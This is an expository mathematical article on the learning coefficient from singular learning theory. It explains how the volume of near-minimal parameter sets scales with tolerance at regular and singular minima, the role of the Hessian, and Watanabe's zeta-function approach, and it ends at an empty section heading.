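# The learning coefficient as a volume exponent: how fast the set of near-minimal parameters shrinks

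## Loss, near-minimal parameters and the meaning of a scaling exponent

The learning coefficient measures how quickly a model's good parameter settings become scarce as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, whose best settings need not be isolated points. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Its definition requires a loss function, a notion of volume and a limit, but models with a single parameter are enough to show most of the idea.

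### Loss and excess loss

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters (in a neural network, the weights). A complete list of them, w = (w₁, …, w_d), is a point in d-dimensional space. Training searches that space for a point with low loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output, which includes squared error and cross-entropy as special cases.

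*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two averages of this score. The training loss is the average over the n examples in a dataset, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the distribution they were drawn from. Only the training loss can be computed in practice, but it changes with every new sample, so the theory uses the population loss.

The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus the minimum of L. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly on the minimum set, which consists of all the minima of L. In Watanabe's work, K stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between the true probability distribution and the model's. The divergence and the population loss differ only by a constant, so subtracting the minimum from either gives the same function. For a network with Gaussian noise of unit variance, trained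 on data that some setting of its weights reproduces exactly, K(w) is half the average squared distance between the network's output and the true function.

### The near-minimal set and its volume

For a tolerance ε > 0, the near-minimal set consists of all parameters in a chosen region whose excess loss is below ε. Its volume V(ε) is a length if the model has one parameter, an area if it has two, and so on.

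The region has to be bounded. If a model has two weights and K = w₁², the second weight is free, so the near-minimal set is an endless strip with infinite area for every ε. Lau and colleagues use a closed ball around a chosen minimum w*, small enough that no parameter inside it has a lower loss, and measure excess loss relative to L(w*). The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Using an entire bounded parameter space as the region gives the global learning coefficient.

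The volume V(ε) also determines how much information it takes to single out the near-minimal set within the ball, which is −log₂(V(ε)/volume of the ball) bits. A set that fills a quarter of the ball takes two bits, and one that fills a thousandth takes about ten. In this sense, a minimum with a large near-minimal set is simple, because finding it takes little information. But the number of bits depends on ε, and nothing in the problem makes one tolerance the right one. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, conclude that we should study how the volume scales with ε, rather than its size at any particular ε.

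### One parameter, worked in full

Take a single weight w in the interval from −1 to 1 and let K(w) = w². The condition w² < ε holds exactly when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the near-minimal set is an interval of length

V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2).

Now let K(w) = w⁴. The condition w⁴ < ε holds when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), and the length is

V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4).

Both losses have their only minimum at zero, and both equal 1 at the ends of the interval. Their near-minimal sets nevertheless differ more and more as the tolerance falls:

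| Tolerance ε | Length for K = w² | Length for K = w⁴ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

The same argument works for any even power. If K(w) = w^(2k) for a whole number k ≥ 1, then V(ε) = 2ε^(1/(2k)), and the exponent is 1/(2k). A larger k makes the curve flatter near its minimum and the exponent smaller.

### The exponent as a slope

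Suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ for some constants c and λ. Taking logarithms gives

log V(ε) = log c + λ log ε,

which is a straight line when one plots log V against log ε. Its slope is the exponent λ, and the prefactor c only shifts the line up or down. The loss K = 100w², for example, has V(ε) = 0.2ε^(1/2): the near-minimal set is ten times shorter than for w² at every tolerance, and the slope is still 1/2.

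For most losses V is not an exact power of ε and the plot bends. The slope at a given tolerance is then the effective exponent at that tolerance, and λ is the value it approaches as ε goes to zero. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, extract the limit from a ratio of two volumes. For any fixed positive number a other than 1,

λ = limit, as ε → 0, of log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a.

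Setting a = 1/2 gives a way to interpret λ without a plot. For small ε, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ. This factor is about 1.41 for K = w² and about 1.19 for K = w⁴. At a minimum with λ = 10, each halving leaves about a thousandth of the near-minimal set. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error.

Since ε is below 1, a smaller λ makes ε^λ larger. Of two minima, the one with the smaller λ therefore has more near-minimal volume around it once ε is small enough. How small ε must be depends on the two prefactors.

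### Weighting the volume by a prior

Bayesian statisticians put a probability density φ(w), the prior, on the parameters before seeing any data. V(ε) then naturally becomes the prior probability of the near-minimal set, which is the integral of φ over that set. If the prior is positive, this changes the value of V(ε) but not the exponent.

If φ lies between two positive constants p and P throughout the region, the weighted volume lies between p and P times the plain volume. The logarithms of the two volumes therefore differ by a bounded amount, which does not affect the limiting slope because log ε tends to minus infinity. For example, a standard normal prior on one weight multiplies the length of a short interval around zero by about 0.4, and that factor goes into c. Only the values of φ near the minimum set matter, since the near-minimal set closes in on it as ε falls.

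The positivity condition cannot be dropped, though. On the interval from −1 to 1, φ(w) = |w| is a valid density, but it vanishes at the minimum of K = w². Integrating it from −√ε to √ε gives V(ε) = ε, so the exponent rises from 1/2 to 1.

Lau and colleagues use the same kind of bound to show that λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change stretches small volumes by a factor between two positive constants. The volume at a fixed tolerance can change, however. For example, measuring w in units a third of the size triples every length in the table above.

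### The Hessian, and regular and singular minima

Classically, the Hessian H describes the bottom of a basin. It is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. Its d eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. To second order, moving a distance s along the direction with eigenvalue h raises the loss by hs²/2. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. The rank of H is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, its determinant is the product of all d eigenvalues, and H is invertible when none of them is zero.

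The Hessian is 2 for K = w² and 200 for K = 100w². It is 0 for both K = w⁴ and K = w⁶, although their exponents are 1/4 and 1/6. So a zero eigenvalue shows that the loss is flatter than quadratic in that direction, but not how much flatter. Treating the number of non-zero eigenvalues as the effective number of parameters doesn't solve this problem. Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, points out that a minimum with a zero Hessian would then have effective dimension zero, as though the parameters made no difference to the loss, which is false.

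A minimum is regular if its Hessian is invertible, and singular otherwise. Every regular minimum is isolated, because the loss rises in every direction away from it. An isolated minimum can still be singular. For example, K = w⁴ has its only minimum at w = 0, where its second derivative is zero.

Much of the literature applies the two words to whole models instead. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions (the model is then "identifiable") and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how sharply the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly, it equals the Hessian of K, so the two usages are closely related. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients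 for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, state the condition in terms of the Hessian, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives a version of the definition for one parameter at a time.

The difference matters because a singular model can have regular minima. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight example,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1,

which slides from the function f₂ at w = 0 to the function f₁ at w = 1. If the data come from f₁, the excess loss is proportional to (1 − w⁸)², which near w = 1 is close to 64(1 − w)², an ordinary quadratic with exponent 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶ and the exponent is 1/16. With the constant of proportionality set to 1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the near-minimal set has length 0.0000125 in the first case and 0.32, nearly a third of the whole interval, in the second. The model is the same in both.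 Only the truth has changed, and with it the exponent.

In their example, f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has the smaller exponent, even though most people would call it more complicated. How simple a function is, in the sense of how few bits are needed to locate it, depends on the model that represents it.

### Why the minima of networks form curves

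Flat isolated points like the minimum of w⁴ are one source of singular minima. In neural networks the more common source is that many parameters compute the same function. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies them:

y = abx.

As a function of x this is a straight line through the origin with slope ab. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 1/2) and (10, 1/10) all give y = x, and in general one can multiply a by any non-zero number and divide b by it without changing a single prediction. If the true slope is 1, the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, and x² averages to 1, the excess loss is

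K(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss (ab − 1)²/2 is minimized on the hyperbola ab = 1. At the point (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the hyperbola. For a fixed a between 1 and 2, say, the values of b with loss at most ε fill an interval of length 2√(2ε)/a. Integrating over this range of a gives an area proportional to ε^(1/2), the same exponent as for a single weight with a quadratic minimum. The second weight affects the prefactor but not the exponent, because the loss is constant along the hyperbola.

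If the true slope is 0 instead, K = ½a²b², and the minimum set consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, where the Hessian is zero. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a²b² on a square as his basic singular example and gives the area of the near-minimal set as order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). An isolated quadratic minimum does not produce the logarithmic factor.

Real networks contain much of this redundancy. A deep linear network, which applies one weight matrix after another with nothing in between, extends abx to a product of matrices. Levine notes that redundancy also arises when a column of one weight matrix is zero, because the corresponding row of the preceding matrix then does not affect the output and can take any value. For feedforward networks built from rectified linear units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), Murfet and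 colleagues report that the Hessian of K is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the truth, so no such parameter is a regular minimum. Hoogland and van Wingerden add that in practice many of a network's Hessian eigenvalues are zero, often more than half. *Dead Directions* (2026) contrasts this with small classical models, where the best fit is an isolated point and moving in any direction makes the fit worse.

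### The two volume laws

At a regular minimum in d dimensions, the volume of the near-minimal set follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2) as ε → 0,

where ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The number of parameters fixes the exponent, and the Hessian enters only through its determinant, in the prefactor c.

The general law, which Watanabe established, is

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1) as ε → 0.

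Here λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and d. Levine assumes a closed and bounded parameter region, a smooth positive prior, and an excess loss that is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around each point. At regular minima, λ = d/2 and m = 1. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ is less than d/2 at singular minima, where 2λ acts as an effective dimension. For a network with a million weights, the near-minimal volume would shrink by a factor of 2^500,000 under the first law each time the tolerance is halved. Under the second law the factor is about 2^λ, where λ depends on the shape of K around its minimum set, and therefore on both the data and the network.

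## The ε^(d/2) law and what the Hessian determinant measures

Near a regular minimum the near-minimal set is approximately an ellipsoid, so elementary geometry gives both the exponent d/2 and the prefactor.

### The volume of the ellipsoid

Place the minimum at w = 0 and suppose first that the excess loss is exactly quadratic, K(w) = ½wᵀHw, where all the eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d of H are positive. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors changes no volumes and removes the cross terms:

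K = ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²).

The points with K < ε fill an ellipsoid. Along the i-th axis the loss reaches ε at a distance of √(2ε/h_i), which is the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction. Stretching a ball of radius 1 by these d half-widths produces the ellipsoid and multiplies the ball's volume by their product. The ball has volume π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and the product of the eigenvalues is det H. Hence

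V(ε) = [π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1)] (2ε)^(d/2) / √det H.

For K = w² we have d = 1, H = 2 and Γ(3/2) = √π/2, and the formula returns the familiar length 2√ε.

Most losses also have cubic and higher terms, but close to the minimum these are small compared with the quadratic part Q. For any small δ > 0, there is a ball around the minimum in which K lies between (1 − δ)Q and (1 + δ)Q. Once ε is small, the near-minimal set therefore contains the ellipsoid Q ≤ ε/(1 + δ) and lies inside the ellipsoid Q ≤ ε/(1 − δ). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the ratio of V(ε) to the formula tends to 1 as ε → 0. This argument assumes that the minimum lies inside the region and that no other point in the region has the same loss. If several regular minima have equal loss, their volumes add and the exponent is still d/2.

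Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, obtains the same formula by calculating the volume of the set of parameters whose distributions cannot be reliably distinguished from a given one with N observations. In his version, the tolerance is κ/N, where κ depends on the accepted error rates, and the Fisher information matrix J replaces H. A hundred times as much data makes each half-width ten times smaller.

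### The formula in bits

Taking −log₂ of the volume gives

−log₂ V(ε) = (d/2) log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂ det H − log₂[(2π)^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1)].

Adding log₂ of a bounded region's volume gives the number of bits needed to single out the near-minimal set within that region. The last term depends only on d, so it is the same for every minimum of a given model.

Apart from that constant, each direction contributes ½ log₂(h_i/ε) bits. Quadrupling one h_i adds one bit at any tolerance, while dividing ε by four adds one bit in every direction, or d bits in total. For a model with 100 parameters, going from ε = 10⁻² to ε = 10⁻⁴ adds 332 bits, none of which come from the determinant.

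Lau and colleagues conclude that d/2 is a valid measure of complexity at a regular minimum but cannot distinguish between regular minima of the same model. The prefactor c can, and they note that log c is sometimes used as a complexity measure for this reason. In a model with a million weights, halving every Hessian eigenvalue reduces the complexity by half a million bits, and the reduction is the same at every small tolerance.

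### A wider basin and a smaller exponent

For example, a model with two parameters might have two minima. At the first, both eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1, so V(ε) = 2πε. At the second, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so √det H = 0.1 and V(ε) = 20πε. The second basin is ten times larger at every ε for which both ellipses fit in the region.

If the eigenvalue 0.01 is instead exactly zero, then K = ½w₁². Within the square where each coordinate runs from −2 to 2, the near-minimal set is a strip of width 2√(2ε) and length 4, so its area is 8√(2ε). The exponent of ε has fallen from 1 to 1/2.

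| Tolerance ε | Eigenvalues 1 and 1 | Eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 | Eigenvalues 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.063 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00063 | 0.0063 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000063 | 0.000063 | 0.011 |

The strip is less than twice as large as the wide ellipse in the first row, 18 times as large in the second and 180 times in the third. Because the strip's exponent is lower by ½, this ratio grows tenfold each time the tolerance falls a hundredfold, whereas the ratio of the wide ellipse to the round one stays constant.

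### The determinant depends on the coordinates

Even among regular minima, the determinant depends on the choice of coordinates, so a smaller one need not indicate anything about the functions the model computes. Suppose a model has one positive weight w and two equally good minima, at w = 1 and w = 10, each with second derivative 1. The two near-minimal intervals then have the same length. In the coordinate s = ln w, the second derivatives become 1 and 100, and the interval at the second minimum is a tenth as long as the one at the first. The exponent is ½ in both coordinates. A linear change of coordinates, such as a change of units, multiplies both lengths by the same factor, but a nonlinear one can change which of two basins is larger.

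Balasubramanian removes this dependence by his choice of prior. Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to √det J, so it gives equal weight to equally distinguishable distributions, however one happens to parametrize them. For the probability of a model family given N observations, he then finds

−ln(probability) = N × (misfit per observation) + (d/2) ln N − ½ ln(det J/det I) + constant + terms of order 1/N,

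where I is the Hessian of the average training loss at the best fit. He reads the ratio det J/det I as the robustness of the family. It is large when the family contains many distinguishable distributions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

When the true distribution belongs to the family, I and J approach the same matrix as N grows, and the robustness term goes to zero. This happens because the factor 1/√det H in the ellipsoid formula cancels the factor √det J in the prior, so every regular minimum that reproduces the true distribution receives the same prior probability for small ε. In ordinary parameter volume, the determinant therefore measures in large part how densely the parametrization covers nearby distributions.

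His expansion assumes a single best fit in the interior of the parameter space, a positive definite Hessian there, and a gap in loss between that fit and any other local minimum. At a singular minimum, the Hessian is not positive definite. Jeffreys' prior doesn't fix this, because its density is zero wherever det J is zero.

### Flat minima as boxes

The idea that good networks sit in large regions of low loss goes back at least to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). The paper defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. It argues that a network in such a region is simple because its weights can be written down with low precision. This argument connects volume to bits, but the paper doesn't measure volume with the Hessian determinant.

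The method uses a box centred on the weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes. Two conditions determine its half-widths. The squared change in the network's outputs must stay below a tolerance everywhere in the box, and each weight, moved alone by its half-width, must change the outputs by the same amount. Both conditions use a linear approximation to the outputs, so they require only first derivatives. The description length is minus the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, and training minimizes it together with the ordinary error. The method makes no Gaussian assumption.

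Each half-width is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so for L weights, the volume of the box is proportional to the tolerance to the power L/2. The tolerance then adds the same constant to the description length of every network. This constant drops out of the gradient, so their algorithm never needs a value for the tolerance. The method therefore assumes the regular exponent, L/2, everywhere and compares only prefactors.

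The model y = abx shows how much area an axis-parallel box can miss. Take the single input x = 1, the target 1, and any point on the hyperbola ab = 1 with positive a and b. With a tolerance τ for the squared output change, the conditions give half-widths √τ/(2b) for a and √τ/(2a) for b, so the box has area τ. The true near-minimal set runs along the hyperbola, which an axis-parallel box cannot follow, and within a bounded region its area is of order √τ.

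In one of their experiments, ten networks with 20 hidden units learned to classify 200 noisy examples for which no classifier could achieve an error rate below 9.27%. The flat-minimum networks came within 0.25 percentage points of this limit, while the networks trained by ordinary backpropagation were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The flat-minimum method had silenced all but one of the hidden units. But an outgoing weight of a completely silent unit has no effect on the output, so its half-width in the volume formula is infinite and the formula fails. The algorithm therefore tends to produce networks close to points where the formula it relies on doesn't work.

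*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the link between flatness and generalization as fairly robust, though it has counterexamples.

### When an eigenvalue reaches zero

The ellipsoid formula diverges as a Hessian eigenvalue goes to zero. For K = ½w₁² + ½hw₂², it gives an area of 2πε/√h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. But within the square where both coordinates run from −2 to 2, the near-minimal set lies in the strip |w₁| ≤ √(2ε), so its area is at most 8√(2ε). At ε = 10⁻⁴ and h = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 62.8, almost four times the area of the whole square, while the actual area within the square is 0.11.

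The error arises when the half-width √(2ε/h) extends past the edge of the region. For a fixed positive h, this no longer happens once ε is small enough. If h = 0, the error occurs at every tolerance ε, and no finite prefactor can fix it because the volume scales as a different power of ε.

### Smooth minimum sets

The most obvious fix is to drop the zero eigenvalues and multiply the rest. This gives the correct exponent if the minimum set is a smooth manifold M (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue, without crossings) and the loss is quadratic in every direction away from M. If H has rank r at every point of M, M has dimension d − r.

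To find the volume, cut the near-minimal set into slices perpendicular to M. The slice at a point p is r-dimensional. On it, K is approximately a quadratic form with matrix H⊥(p), whose eigenvalues are the r non-zero eigenvalues of H at p. The ellipsoid formula in r dimensions gives the volume of the slice, and adding up the slices along M gives

V(ε) ≈ [(2πε)^(r/2)/Γ(r/2 + 1)] ∫ dp/√det H⊥(p),

where the integral runs over the part of M inside the region. If M bends, neighbouring slices fan out on one side and crowd together on the other, but this matters less and less as the slices shrink. A prior adds a factor φ(p) to the integrand.

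We can check the formula on the hyperbola ab = 1. The non-zero eigenvalue at (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a², which rises from 2 at a = 1 to 4.25 at a = 2. An element of arc length is √(1 + 1/a⁴) da, so the integrand simplifies to da/a. Between a = 1 and a = 2, the formula gives V(ε) ≈ 2√(2ε) ln 2, or about 1.96√ε. Direct integration gives the same result, since at each fixed a the values of b in the set form an interval of length 2√(2ε)/a.

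If we evaluated the determinant only at (1, 1) and dropped the zero eigenvalue, we would get 2√ε. This has the correct power of ε, but it is the valley's width, not its area. To compare two valleys of equal rank, we need the whole integral, which accounts for their lengths. The integral may diverge where branches of the minimum set cross, and the formula does not apply there.

Balasubramanian proposes essentially this treatment for degenerate cases. He suggests choosing new parameters, some of which run along the degenerate directions, and factoring out the volume of that subspace, but he leaves examples to future work. In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll works through the simplest case, in which K is a sum of r squares with constant coefficients and the remaining parameters are free. He puts a normal prior on the free parameters, which makes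 their part of the integral a finite constant, and obtains the exponent r/2.

### Counting dimensions instead of measuring volume

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) considers the dimension of a network's set of minima instead of its literal volume, because the set usually extends to infinity. Suppose a network with N weights and a single output number fits k training examples exactly. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, so the set of perfect fits usually has dimension at least N − k.

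The same count limits the rank of the Hessian. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the network's output on the k inputs. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, its Hessian at a perfect fit is 2GGᵀ, which has the same rank as G, at most k. If the k gradients are linearly independent, the perfect fits form a smooth manifold of dimension N − k and the exponent for the training loss is k/2. With 20 weights and 4 examples, the exponent is 2 instead of N/2 = 10.

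The rank is lower than k if the gradients are linearly dependent. Hebbar attributes this to the network discarding information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients with respect to all later weights coincide, so the two columns of G can differ only in the entries for earlier weights. He expected training to favour the resulting higher-dimensional sets, but in his first experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and 4 examples, dimension was a poor predictor of which solution training found. He presented these results as preliminary and said they confused him.

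In comments on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn pointed out that the relation between the two ranks depends on the loss function, and that Hebbar should state the squared-error assumption explicitly. Lucius Bushnaq objected that weighting the parameters by a prior makes volume meaningful again, and that the steepness of the non-flat directions then matters a great deal. In the slice formula, the rank determines the exponent, while the steepness and the prior determine the constant.

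Hebbar also acknowledges that although a high-dimensional minimum set forces the rank down, a low rank does not guarantee a high-dimensional minimum set. For example, a network with output w² and target 0 has loss w⁴, whose minimum is an isolated point where the rank is zero.

### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

Another repair replaces det H with det(H + cI) for some small positive c. No eigenvalue is then zero, so the formula returns a finite number, but that number depends on c. For K = ½w₁² in two dimensions, it is about 62.5ε if c = 0.01 and 628ε if c = 0.0001. With d − r zero eigenvalues, a hundredfold reduction in c multiplies the volume by 10^(d−r). If two minima have different numbers of zero eigenvalues, the choice of c can decide which of them appears larger. For fixed c, the formula also scales as ε^(d/2), even where the true exponent is r/2.

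The formula is correct as it stands in one case, when training actually adds the penalty (c/2)|w|² to the loss and the minimum is at the origin. The Hessian of the penalized loss there is H + cI, and the minimum is regular. But the formula then gives the volume for the penalized loss, which is a poor guide to the volume for the original loss at tolerances where the penalty dominates.

A Gaussian calculation shows how c would have to behave to give the right exponent. Replace the sharp cut-off K < ε by the smooth weight e^(−K/ε), and average it over a normal distribution centred on the minimum with variance σ² in each direction. For a quadratic K, the result is

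(ε/σ²)^(d/2) / √det(H + (ε/σ²)I).

This adds ε/σ² to each eigenvalue, an amount that shrinks with the tolerance. A non-zero eigenvalue h contributes the factor 1/√(1 + σ²h/ε), which is proportional to √ε for small ε. A zero eigenvalue contributes a factor of 1. The exponent is therefore r/2, which agrees with the slice formula. For w⁴, however, this calculation gives an exponent of 0 instead of 1/4, because it uses only second derivatives.

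### Exponents add for separate variables

To go beyond second derivatives one needs a way to combine quadratic directions with flatter ones. Suppose the parameters split into two groups, u and v, with

K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v),

and that the region and the prior split in the same way. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two volume functions, with exponents λ₁ and λ₂ and multiplicities m₁ and m₂. If u has already used up an amount t of the tolerance, v can use at most ε − t. Adding up over t gives the convolution

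V(ε) = ∫ V₂(ε − t) dV₁(t), with t running from 0 to ε,

where dV₁(t) is the volume of the points u whose loss lies between t and t + dt. For pure powers V₁ = c₁ε^λ₁ and V₂ = c₂ε^λ₂, substituting t = εs takes the powers of ε out of the integral, and what remains is a standard beta integral:

V(ε) = c₁c₂ [Γ(λ₁ + 1)Γ(λ₂ + 1)/Γ(λ₁ + λ₂ + 1)] ε^(λ₁+λ₂).

So the exponents add. For K = w₁² + w₂⁴, the exponent is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the prefactor is about 3.5. Applying the rule repeatedly to d one-dimensional quadratics reproduces the ellipsoid formula, including its gamma function.

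The logarithmic factors follow from a simple comparison. If K₁ and K₂ are both below ε/2, their sum is below ε, and if the sum is below ε then so is each part. Therefore

V₁(ε/2)V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε)V₂(ε).

Both ends are constant multiples of ε^(λ₁+λ₂) (log(1/ε))^(m₁+m₂−2) to leading order. The general law has the logarithm to the power m − 1, so the combined multiplicity is m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. If neither part has a logarithm, the sum has none.

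Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the same rule using the integral of e^(−NK) over the parameters. For large N, this integral behaves like the volume at a tolerance of about 1/N. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral factors into an integral over u and an integral over v, and the logarithms of the two factors add.

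### What the rank says about the exponent

The sum rule applies to a general minimum thanks to the splitting lemma, a standard result about smooth functions. If the Hessian has rank r at a minimum, there are coordinates near it in which

K = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v),

where v stands for the other d − r coordinates and all second derivatives of g vanish at the minimum. The change of coordinates is smooth and invertible, so it preserves the exponent. The squares contribute r/2 and no logarithm, which leaves

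λ = r/2 + λ_g,

where λ_g is the exponent of g in a small neighbourhood. The multiplicity, too, comes entirely from g.

Since λ_g cannot be negative, λ is at least r/2. Equality holds exactly when g is zero throughout a neighbourhood, which is the case of a smooth minimum set with quadratic slices. For any other analytic g, the volume of the points with g < ε shrinks as a positive power of ε, possibly with logarithmic factors, so λ is greater than r/2.

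For an upper bound, note that g is never negative, because K isn't. Its cubic terms must then vanish as well, since a cubic that is positive in one direction is negative in the opposite one. Close to the minimum, g is therefore at most a constant times |v|⁴. Lin gives the comparison rule needed here: if one non-negative function is at most a constant times another, its exponent is no larger. The function |v|⁴ in d − r dimensions has exponent (d − r)/4, so

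r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4 ≤ d/2.

λ equals d/2 only at a regular minimum, where r = d. Watanabe's general bound λ ≤ d/2 is therefore strict at every singular minimum, and each zero eigenvalue of the Hessian lowers the upper bound by at least 1/4. The loss w⁴, with d = 1 and r = 0, attains the lowered bound of 1/4. If a network has a million weights and half of its Hessian eigenvalues are zero, λ lies between 250,000 and 375,000, while the regular law would give 500,000.

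Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also use the rank as a lower bound. They note that half the rank equals the learning coefficient only if the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms, which it is not if it is quartic in some direction or if the minimum set intersects itself. The minimum set of ½a²b², for example, is the two crossing axes. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the bounds allow any exponent from 0 to 1/2. The actual exponent is 1/2, but finding it requires the fourth-order term a²b², which the Hessian at the origin does not contain.

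## The general volume law and why it holds

At a singular minimum, the Hessian gives only a range for λ, and the higher-order terms of K determine its value. Watanabe proved that every analytic excess loss has a definite exponent. His proof also shows how to calculate it by changing coordinates until K is a product of powers, then calculating λ from those powers.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

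Let W be a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space that finitely many analytic inequalities cut out, such as a ball or a cube. Let K be a real-analytic excess loss on W that is zero at some interior point but not throughout any open part of W. Let the prior φ be smooth and positive. Then the general volume law holds,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1) as ε → 0,

with a positive rational λ, a whole number m between 1 and d, and a constant c > 0.

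*An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) makes essentially the same assumptions about the region, the function and the weight. Lin also allows priors that vanish where some analytic function vanishes. The theorem still holds for these priors, but they can change λ, as |w| did for K = w².

### The zeta function

For a complex number z with positive real part, define

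ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over W. The parameters whose loss lies between t and t + dt have total prior probability dV(t), and K^z is approximately t^z at each of them. Adding up the integral by loss instead of by location gives

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z dV(t).

So ζ depends on K and φ only through V, and the d-dimensional integral has become a one-dimensional integral, called a Mellin transform.

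For negative z, K^z is infinite on the minimum set, and the integral converges only if the near-minimal set shrinks fast enough to compensate. Suppose that K takes values between 0 and 1 and that V(t) = ct^λ. Then

ζ(z) = cλ ∫ t^(z+λ−1) dt = cλ/(z + λ), with t running from 0 to 1.

The integral converges only when the real part of z is greater than −λ, but the expression on the right is defined at every z except −λ. Using that expression to extend ζ is called analytic continuation. A function that grows like 1/(z + λ)^m near −λ has a pole of order m there, so the extended ζ has a pole of order 1 at −λ, the negative of the exponent.

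Logarithms in V raise the order of the pole, because

∫ t^(z+λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1) dt = (m−1)!/(z + λ)^m, again with t from 0 to 1.

The position of the pole therefore gives the power of ε, and its order gives the power of the logarithm.

Authors differ on the sign of z. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) integrates K^z, so λ is minus the largest pole. Lin integrates K^(−z), so the poles are positive and λ is the smallest. Geometers often define λ without analytic continuation, as the value of s at which ∫K^(−s) dw stops converging.

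### Products of powers

Now suppose that K is already a product of even powers on the cube where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and that the volume element carries powers of its own:

K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), dw = |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d) du.

The exponents k_i and h_i are non-negative whole numbers. The powers h_i usually come from a change of coordinates, which multiplies volumes by its Jacobian determinant. With a constant prior equal to 1, the integral splits into d one-dimensional integrals:

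ζ(z) = ∏ ∫ |u_i|^(2k_i z + h_i) du_i = ∏ 2/(2k_i z + h_i + 1).

The i-th factor has a pole at z = −(h_i + 1)/(2k_i) if k_i is positive, and no pole if k_i = 0. The largest pole of the product is therefore at −λ, where

λ = the smallest of the ratios (h_i + 1)/(2k_i),

and its order m is the number of coordinates that attain this smallest ratio.

For K = w² with prior |w|, k = 1 and h = 1, so the formula gives λ = 1, which agrees with direct integration. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, an example that Lau and colleagues use, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The flatter coordinate, w₂, determines the exponent, and w₁ affects only the constant. For a sum such as w₁² + w₂⁴, by contrast, the two exponents add, so λ = 3/4.

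In practice, smooth positive functions usually multiply both K and the volume element. One can absorb the factor in K into one of the coordinates. Lin expands the factor in the volume element as a Taylor series, whose constant term produces the poles above. A term with an extra power u_i^j moves the i-th pole further left, to −(h_i + 1 + j)/(2k_i). The largest pole therefore keeps its position and order.

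### Resolving the singularities

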